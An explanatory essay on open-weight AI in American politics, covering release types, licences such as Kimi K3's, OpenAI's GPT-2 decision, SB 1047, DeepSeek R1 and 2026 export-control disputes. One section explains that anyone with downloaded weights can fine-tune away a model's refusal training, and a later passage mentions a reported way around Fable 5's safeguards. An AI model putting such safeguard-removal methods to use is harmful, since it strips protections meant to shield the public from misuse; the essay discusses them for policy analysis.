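# Open-source AI in American politics, and how public framing affects what developers publish

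## What "open" means in AI and what a developer can publish

In American politics, "open-source AI" usually means AI models that anyone can download, run and alter without going through the company that made them. Some American companies and officials regard these models as a national asset, others as a danger, and many as both. Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 24 letter that describes downloadable models as a foundation of American strength but acknowledges that they carry "real and distinct risks". Days earlier, the press had reported that the administration was considering whether to restrict Americans' access to such models, particularly Chinese ones. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, noted these reports in *Openness Made All of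 This Possible*.

People in this dispute use "open" to mean several different things. This section begins with what a company has when it finishes training a model, and which parts of that it can give away.

### What a developer can publish

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's software has the model predict the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be a little better. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That fits on an ordinary hard drive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,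 Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whoever downloads the weights gets the result of that spending without repeating it.

A developer can publish any of the following, together or separately:

- A research paper explains the design and the training method. A rival with enough computing power can try to rebuild the model from it, and everyone else can learn from it or criticise it.
- Code comes in two parts, and developers often publish only one. Inference code runs a finished model. Training code shows how the developer made the model, including how it filtered the data. Meta supplied only inference code with its Llama models.
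- Weights let an outsider run the model on their own machines, keep sensitive data there, study the model's inner workings, and train it further for a new task, which practitioners call fine-tuning.
- Training data lets an outsider check what the model learned from, for instance whether the answers to a well-known test were in it. With the training code and a great deal of computing power, it also makes a rebuild possible.
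- Evaluation results are scores on tests of skill or safety. They let buyers and officials compare models, but without access to the model a reader has to take the developer's own runs on trust.

Amazon's announcement of its open model Ergo (Amazon, 2026), for example, includes a long table of scores and marks those that came from independent leaderboards. Because Amazon also published Ergo's weights, a sceptic with enough hardware can rerun the public tests. Scientists also need to rerun models for routine replication. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise colleagues to start with small open models, since a second team can replicate a finding only if it can reproduce the task that the language model performed.

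### From closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. The table follows their scale but replaces some of their examples with newer models. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to another's.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through an app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
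| API access | Build the model into other software | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the provider's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made the model, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
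| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

The first four rows list closed models, which outsiders can use, if at all, only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or the full training code. Flamingo and BLOOM, both from 2022, are older than the other models; companies seldom advertise a model they keep entirely to themselves.

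These labels fit releases better than they fit companies. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as a closed model, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss. Google keeps Gemini closed and publishes the weights of Gemma. A model can also change rows in the table. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. A developer can make a model more open at any time, but it cannot close the model again after publishing the weights.

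### The Open Source Initiative's definition

In software, "open source" has meant for decades that the author publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. This definition doesn't fit AI models well, because people don't write a model's weights by hand and can't read them the way a programmer reads code. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition to establish an equivalent for AI.

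Under the definition, anyone must be free to use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. These four freedoms are of little use without the right materials, so the definition also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer may still require anyone who shares a modified version to do so under the same terms.

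A rule requiring developers to publish all their raw training data would permanently exclude a hospital consortium that trains a model on patient records, because it cannot post those records online. The definition therefore asks for a complete description of all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and for lists of where to find the public portions and where to obtain the rest from third parties, for a fee if necessary. The Initiative's own summary, on its page *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, states a stronger requirement, that developers share all the training data they legally can.

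Most famous "open-source" models do not qualify as open source. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices in companies and public bodies, list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among the models that do not comply, and OLMo and Pythia among the examples of open-source AI. A model can fail because the developer has not published a required part, typically the data information or the training code. It can also fail because of its licence, however much the developer has published. Llama fails both ways. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that "open-source" often overstates how transparent an advanced model is, and uses "open-weight" instead. "Open-weight" is the better term, and some developers have adopted it. Willison observed that Moonshot consistently calls Kimi K3 "open weight" and does not call its licence open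 source.

### What a licence can ask for: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model free of charge, subject to conditions.

One condition applies to companies that sell access to models as a service, meaning that their customers can send the model their own inputs or fine-tune it. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. That total includes all of the group's revenue, not just revenue from Kimi. Under another condition, any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

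A bank of any size that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company that wants to rent the model out almost certainly has to negotiate a separate agreement. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. This condition alone keeps the model from qualifying as open source under the Initiative's definition, since a user who needs a separate agreement has to ask for permission.

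The condition also bears on one of the main economic claims for open models. The July letter argues that open weights lower costs by making cloud providers compete. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at exactly Moonshot's own price. The matching prices may reflect the agreements or simply what the model costs to run.

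American developers set conditions too. According to Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo*, the model's licence lets people run, modify and redistribute it, including in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. That condition is reasonable enough, but it doesn't allow use "for any purpose", so Ergo is not open source in the strict sense either.

Such terms may not bind everyone in practice. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A large cloud company will probably comply because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but someone who intends serious harm has no reason to.

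### No recall, and removable safeguards

Two technical facts carry most of the political weight in this subject.

Nobody can recall published weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post models and code, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers. But copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain. Flaws are also harder to fix. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer by changing the model on its own servers, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. A thief could copy closed weights too, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

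Users can also remove the safeguards in published weights. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly through additional training, which adjusts the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and undo the adjustment. Closed models have other protections, such as filters on what users type and staff who watch for abuse, but the company runs these itself and they do not come with downloaded weights. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

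Developers' most promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also say it is still hard to test how well any such protection would withstand a real attacker.

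Fine-tuning is hard to make policy for because it is both useful and dangerous. It lets a clinic adapt a model to medical notes and gives speakers of a small language a model that works for them. No one has found a way to publish weights that can be retrained only for beneficial purposes.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only the strong model's answers, not its weights, so a company can distill a closed model through the same paid service that ordinary customers use. Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission, and accusations of this became part of the argument in Washington in 2026. The signatories of the July letter want lawmakers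 to distinguish the technique from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that closed labs should sell American open-weight developers the right to distill their models.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that an open release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other technology already make possible. If a model can explain something that any search engine also turns up, publishing it adds little risk, however alarming the answer looks in isolation. The idea is sound, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Once one company has published a capable model, a second company can publish an equally capable one and truthfully say that it added almost no risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last,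 can add up to a large increase in risk that no single assessment would have caught.

### Who publishes open models in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the capable open-weight models. Hedlin, writing in September 2026, named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them, all of them Chinese. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training after the initial stage, and it released the weights on November 4. Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own AI systems (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so a user could run a leading Chinese model on Chinese hardware.

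Amazon published Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Two days later, Raschka (2026) compared the leading models on a common index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, about three months behind the best closed model, and Ergo was roughly three months behind Kimi. Amazon's own figures give a similar order on DeepSWE, a public coding test: 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2 for Ergo, 69.5 for GLM 5.3, 59.1 for Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and 56.6 for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Ergo scores higher than Kimi on Amazon's internal coding test, but outsiders cannot rerun that test.

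Amazon's comparison includes neither OLMo, the fully open model in the table above, nor Apertus, which a Swiss national initiative publishes. For now, American companies do not compare China's models with the open models that outsiders can study most completely.

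## How open publication became a safety question, 2015 to 2025

The American laboratories that now keep their best models closed began as enthusiastic publishers. OpenAI, which put the idea in its name, described itself in its founding statement of December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion.

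OpenAI's founders supported openness partly for scientific reasons and partly because of concerns about power. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, and as widely and evenly distributed as possible. Musk, who chaired the organisation jointly with Altman, also defended openness on safety grounds. He told an interviewer that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have AI superpowers. Three years later, OpenAI acted on a safety argument against openness.

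OpenAI's founders had a reservation about safety. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quotes their sentence about distribution as ending "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely".

Most of the field already worked the way OpenAI promised to. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes sharing models and code as routine and expected. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted their papers online, sometimes with the code. It was in the companies' interest to allow this, because talented researchers build their reputations by publishing, and a laboratory that forbade it would have struggled to hire them.

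### Bostrom on when openness helps and when it harms

That observation about hiring comes from *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, knew of no earlier academic work on the question. His paper was circulating by August 2016, when *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) listed it among the contributions to a year of debate that also included OpenAI's announcement.

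Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He thought this was good for society in the short term, because software costs almost nothing to copy and free release lets more people use it. The medium-term effects were harder to judge. If a law or a strong norm forced every company to publish, companies might invest less in research because rivals could copy the results. But a single laboratory that chose to publish would probably speed up progress, since other companies' incentives would stay mostly intact.

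His worry was about the long term. If all AI developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader then finishes a very powerful system and needs six more months to make it controllable. It can take that time if its lead is large, but in a close race a less careful rival will overtake it, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower, because a leader needs a comfortable margin to accept the handicap without losing its place.

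Bostrom weighed this against the founders' own argument that openness makes it harder for one company to monopolise the benefits. He accepted their argument only in part, because spreading a technology widely is dangerous if attack turns out to be easier than defence. His example was a cheap engineered microorganism with no affordable protection against it. He also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because developers who share code may also share its flaws. He was more favourable to partial openness, in which outsiders help with a project's safety work and can supervise its plans and goals.

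Bostrom's paper already contains most of the later arguments, but he was thinking about ideas and code more than about finished models. He argued that a developer with more computing power keeps an advantage even if it publishes everything it knows. Publishing the weights gives away much of that advantage, because the computing power was used to produce them. His argument about close races therefore applies more strongly to open weights than to the openness he had in mind. He says little about ordinary misuse such as fraud or propaganda, which OpenAI cited when it first held a model back.

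### GPT-2: a model held back for safety

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3, the Chinese model described earlier, has nearly two thousand times as many. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent English. On familiar topics it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, but it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

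OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the laboratory would not release the dataset, the training code or the full model's weights. OpenAI did publish a research paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. Its stated reason for withholding the rest was that people might use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It gave the examples of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam.

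OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build a similar model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. Biologists and computer security researchers had long debated when to publish dangerous findings, and OpenAI thought AI researchers would need to do the same. A year earlier, it had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

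In May, OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, which meant publishing progressively larger versions of the model and studying how people used each one before publishing the next. OpenAI released a version with 345 million weights that month, one with more than twice as many in August, and the full model in November. It gave selected partners early access to the larger versions to study the risks. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others were likely to replicate it, and whether there were signs of misuse.

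Many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's policy. François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for AI, was among those who called it fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2019). Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, said it would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from rebuilding the model. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that the laboratory was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones.

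Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the most careful criticism in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that no AI laboratory had previously refused to open-source its work for safety reasons. Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy things from technologies that deceive people. He argued that governments have to restrict nuclear materials because knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, whereas people who know about Photoshop learn to distrust doctored photographs. He considered GPT-2 to be like Photoshop and concluded that publicity was a better defence than secrecy. He added that other researchers could not check OpenAI's results without the model, and that if OpenAI still wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date.

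The same magazine also ran a defence. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that the comparison with Photoshop was too reassuring, because fake media was easier to make than ever before and people relied more heavily on social media for the truth than they ever had. Specialists in AI policy mostly took OpenAI's side. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing potentially harmful research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

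For a while, the norm of withholding models spread. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and withheld the large versions, as OpenAI noted in its six-month review. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but he kept it private after talking with OpenAI and others. Several other people replicated the model in whole or in part, and some researchers told MIT Technology Review that these replications had made withholding it pointless.

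OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code written to do so and no actual cases. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

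These results favour the critics, though not decisively. By November, the August version had been available to download for about three months, and its text was almost as convincing as the November version's. People who wanted to generate propaganda of that quality could already do so. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and spammers do not usually publish their methods. GPT-2 was probably too weak to test OpenAI's release policy.

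### What researchers thought in 2019

The online reaction made the field look more hostile to restraint than it was. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran from September 16 to October 13, 2019, when OpenAI had released all but the largest version of GPT-2. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 completed at least part of it.

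In the survey, 59 percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it, though only 20 percent agreed strongly. Eighty-four percent said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, while 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Answers from academia and industry did not differ significantly.

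On a six-step scale, respondents on average thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models, so the figure of 22 percent does not mean that the other 78 percent wanted models kept secret. The results also call for caution because only 17 percent of those invited took part. Still, the survey suggests that publishing the trained model was never as firm a norm as publishing the ideas. Most respondents could have accepted what OpenAI did with GPT-2, at least in principle. They rated OpenAI among the more trusted companies and Facebook, which later became the best-known American publisher of open weights, as the least trustworthy American company.

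### GPT-4 and the argument from competition

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main models, and much of the industry did the same. Developers still described how they had built their models, but OpenAI withheld that too when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it would share some details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

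For GPT-2, OpenAI had given only safety reasons. This time it listed competition first, and so did Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, who had co-written the 2015 statement. He told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* (2023) that the main reason for the secrecy was "a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. Six weeks afterwards he gave the same account in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said that openness prevented the concentration of power and was a great thing for weaker models, but that it would become obviously irresponsible at some level of ability. In his view, AI had not reached that level and was still in a "competitive phase".

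Sutskever's best-known remark from that spring was about OpenAI's earlier openness. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he told *The Verge*, as reported by Fortune (2023). He was talking about the extremely powerful AI he expected in the future. People who quote the line as OpenAI's explanation for keeping GPT-4 secret leave out what he said elsewhere that same day.

Sceptics attributed the change to commercial interest. As Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, some observers pointed out that the laboratories became secretive just as their models became worth money. Sutskever's account of 2023 largely supports this explanation. The safety concern may still have been sincere, since OpenAI had acted on it in 2019, when GPT-2 had little commercial value. But from GPT-4 onwards, outsiders could no longer tell from OpenAI's secrecy alone how much each reason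 mattered to the company.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Until 2023, the argument over open publication was mostly among researchers and companies. Senators took it up because of LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models. Meta announced the model on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. On March 3 somebody leaked them, and soon anyone could download the model through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Staged release works only if nobody leaks the later stages, and a leak had already disrupted the release of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company had planned to offer it through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

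On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which had questioned Sam Altman about AI the month before (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023). In their letter (2023), they accused Meta of putting "a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors" without meaningful preparation. They wrote that ChatGPT refused a request for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while LLaMA complied. The senators argued that a company can update a central service when people abuse it, but an open model stays available to criminals permanently.

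The senators applied the safety frame to fraud, harassment and obscene material more than to catastrophe. Their evidence of harm from LLaMA itself was thin. They cited people who used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot whose makers took it offline because it gave wrong and troubling answers. Their argument that Meta could not undo the release was much stronger.

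The senators also conceded that open-source software could be "an extraordinary resource for furthering science" and that open AI could help keep a few corporations from dominating the field. They asked Meta what risk assessments it had made, whether it had considered alternatives such as access through an API, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish, but they did not ask it to stop publishing models. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download.

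By then both sides had adopted stark language. Björkegren quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, as calling open-sourcing "sheer catastrophe". CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who considered the dangers of proprietary AI "considerably higher" than any imagined catastrophe from open models. It also quotes another supporter of open models, who accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments would require licences and protect those companies from competition. This was a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established companies they were supposed to restrain, and supporters of openness could use it to answer almost any safety proposal.

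### Biden's order and the NTIA report

Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, dealt with "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), the term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The White House said that publishing such a model's weights could greatly benefit innovation but carried "substantial security risks", such as users removing the safeguards. The section framed the issue as safety versus innovation and did not mention China.

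The section told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back within 270 days, but imposed no restrictions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, published the report in July 2024 (Publicnow, 2024). NTIA based its *Recommendations* on marginal risk. It found "not sufficient evidence" of such risk to justify restricting weights at the time, but also too little evidence to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate.

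NTIA recommended that the government monitor the field. For each specific danger, it said, officials should choose indicators, set thresholds in advance and decide what to do if a model crossed them. They should pay particular attention to closed models, because the best closed model's abilities today are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. NTIA called the lag between the two the "policymaking runway". The government may never be able to remove a dangerous open model from circulation, so any restriction has to come before the runway ends. If officials did find serious danger, they could require licences before release or allow public access only through hosted services.

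This was a reasonable plan, but it depended on the government monitoring the risks and responding to them, and NTIA itself said the government could not yet do so effectively for many of them. The agency also showed how quickly a simple legal threshold can go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after Biden signed the order, had too few weights to count as a dual-use model, but it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which had enough, on a number of tests.

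### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was collecting evidence, California came close to regulating on its own. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" (such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage), and be able to shut the model down.

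The shutdown requirement alarmed developers of open models because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in *Fortune* that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Wiener amended the bill to limit the requirement to copies under the developer's control and to make anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result.

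The amendments left a harder disagreement unresolved. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models would not cause critical harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor customers' use or cut them off, as the developer of a closed model can, and users can train away the safeguards. Opponents therefore believed the bill would in effect forbid publishing the strongest models. Supporters answered that a company should not publish a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Both sides understood the bill correctly but disagreed about how likely such harms were and who should bear the burden of uncertainty.

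The bill drew unusual coalitions. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, as did Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had advised OpenAI when it promised to publish its work.

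The Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. He wrote, on safety grounds, that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the value of open models, so it left unresolved whether a state should restrict them.

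### DeepSeek R1 and the turn to China

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 in September 2024 and kept its weights secret, so the runway for this ability, in NTIA's terms, was about four months.

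A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries" and said a cheaper method could be good. He used the China frame to call for more competition, not for restrictions on open models.

After DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed keeping DeepSeek's app off government devices. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and, because it was open, "a profound gift to the world".

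Andreessen's two remarks describe the problem that R1 created for American policy. An American company could download the model, run it on its own servers and benefit from Chinese research for free. But if developers around the world built on Chinese models, China would gain influence over the technology. R1 also weakened the case for restricting American open models on safety grounds, since a ban in the United States would not have stopped DeepSeek. It did not show that open models were safe, and if one were seriously dangerous, its Chinese origin would be a further problem for Washington.

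### The 2025 Action Plan

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, called for "leading open models founded on American values". It said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It also said that start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider, and that companies and agencies could keep sensitive data on their own machines. The plan repeated the scientific argument from 2015 that academics need access to weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

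The plan's passage on open models listed only benefits. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration told the Commerce Department to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks and to examine Chinese models for signs of official censorship. The administration left developers to decide whether to publish their models and gave the government the task of creating a supportive environment. It framed open models mainly in terms of competition with China, and secondarily in terms of science.

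### Parties, frames and policy

Party affiliation explains little of this history. Hawley criticized open release in both 2023 and 2025, but he worried first about fraud committed with an American model and later about dependence on China. His 2025 bill took a different approach from the plan that a president of his own party published six months later. In California, a Democrat wrote SB 1047 and a Democratic legislature passed it, but a Democratic governor vetoed it with the approval of prominent Democrats in Congress.

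Federal policy also changed less than the language did. Under both Biden and Trump, an American developer could publish its weights without government permission. In its last days, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

The two administrations allowed open models for different reasons. NTIA did not restrict them because it lacked evidence of added danger, so a clear case of serious harm would have called its position into question. The Action Plan promoted them because they would spread American technology and values abroad. That reasoning is harder to apply in late 2026, when most of the capable open models come from China.

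## The dispute in Washington in 2026

A year after the Action Plan promised to support open models, the same administration was debating whether to keep Americans from using the best ones, because they were Chinese. The debate began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model with a striking ability to hack computer systems. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that announcement prompted the White House to start working on an executive order.

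### The June 2 order on early access

President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks raised concerns. Sacks had by then left his post as the White House's AI chief and was an outside adviser. The lobbying firm BGR gives this account in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed a milder version of the order, Executive Order 14409.

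The order is mostly about hacking. Trump told officials to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners with officials. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

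The text does not mention open models. The word "publication" protects them incidentally, but the scheme suits a company that releases a model first to the government, then to a few partners, then to customers. A developer of open weights could take part by delaying their release for a month. Before publishing, it would have to fix any problems officials found, because it could not recall the weights afterwards.

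In its July analysis, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join or officials define the covered models too narrowly. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, which Biden's order had emphasised, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

### The restriction on Anthropic's newest models

Ten days later, on the afternoon of June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

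The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said that the method came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. This is Anthropic's account of its own case, and the government did not detail its concern in the directive.

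Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) described this as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned for American organisations first.

OpenAI had also come under pressure by then. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until July for permission to launch more widely. Two people told CNBC that the administration was now choosing who got early access to new models, although a White House official denied that it gives approvals (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Center for American Progress concluded that the system was voluntary "in name only".

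The government could hold back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because they are closed models whose developers control every copy. Applying the same licence requirement to open weights before release would amount to a ban on publishing them, because a developer cannot stop foreigners from downloading a public file. Applying it after release would achieve almost nothing, because the developer would not control the copies already downloaded.

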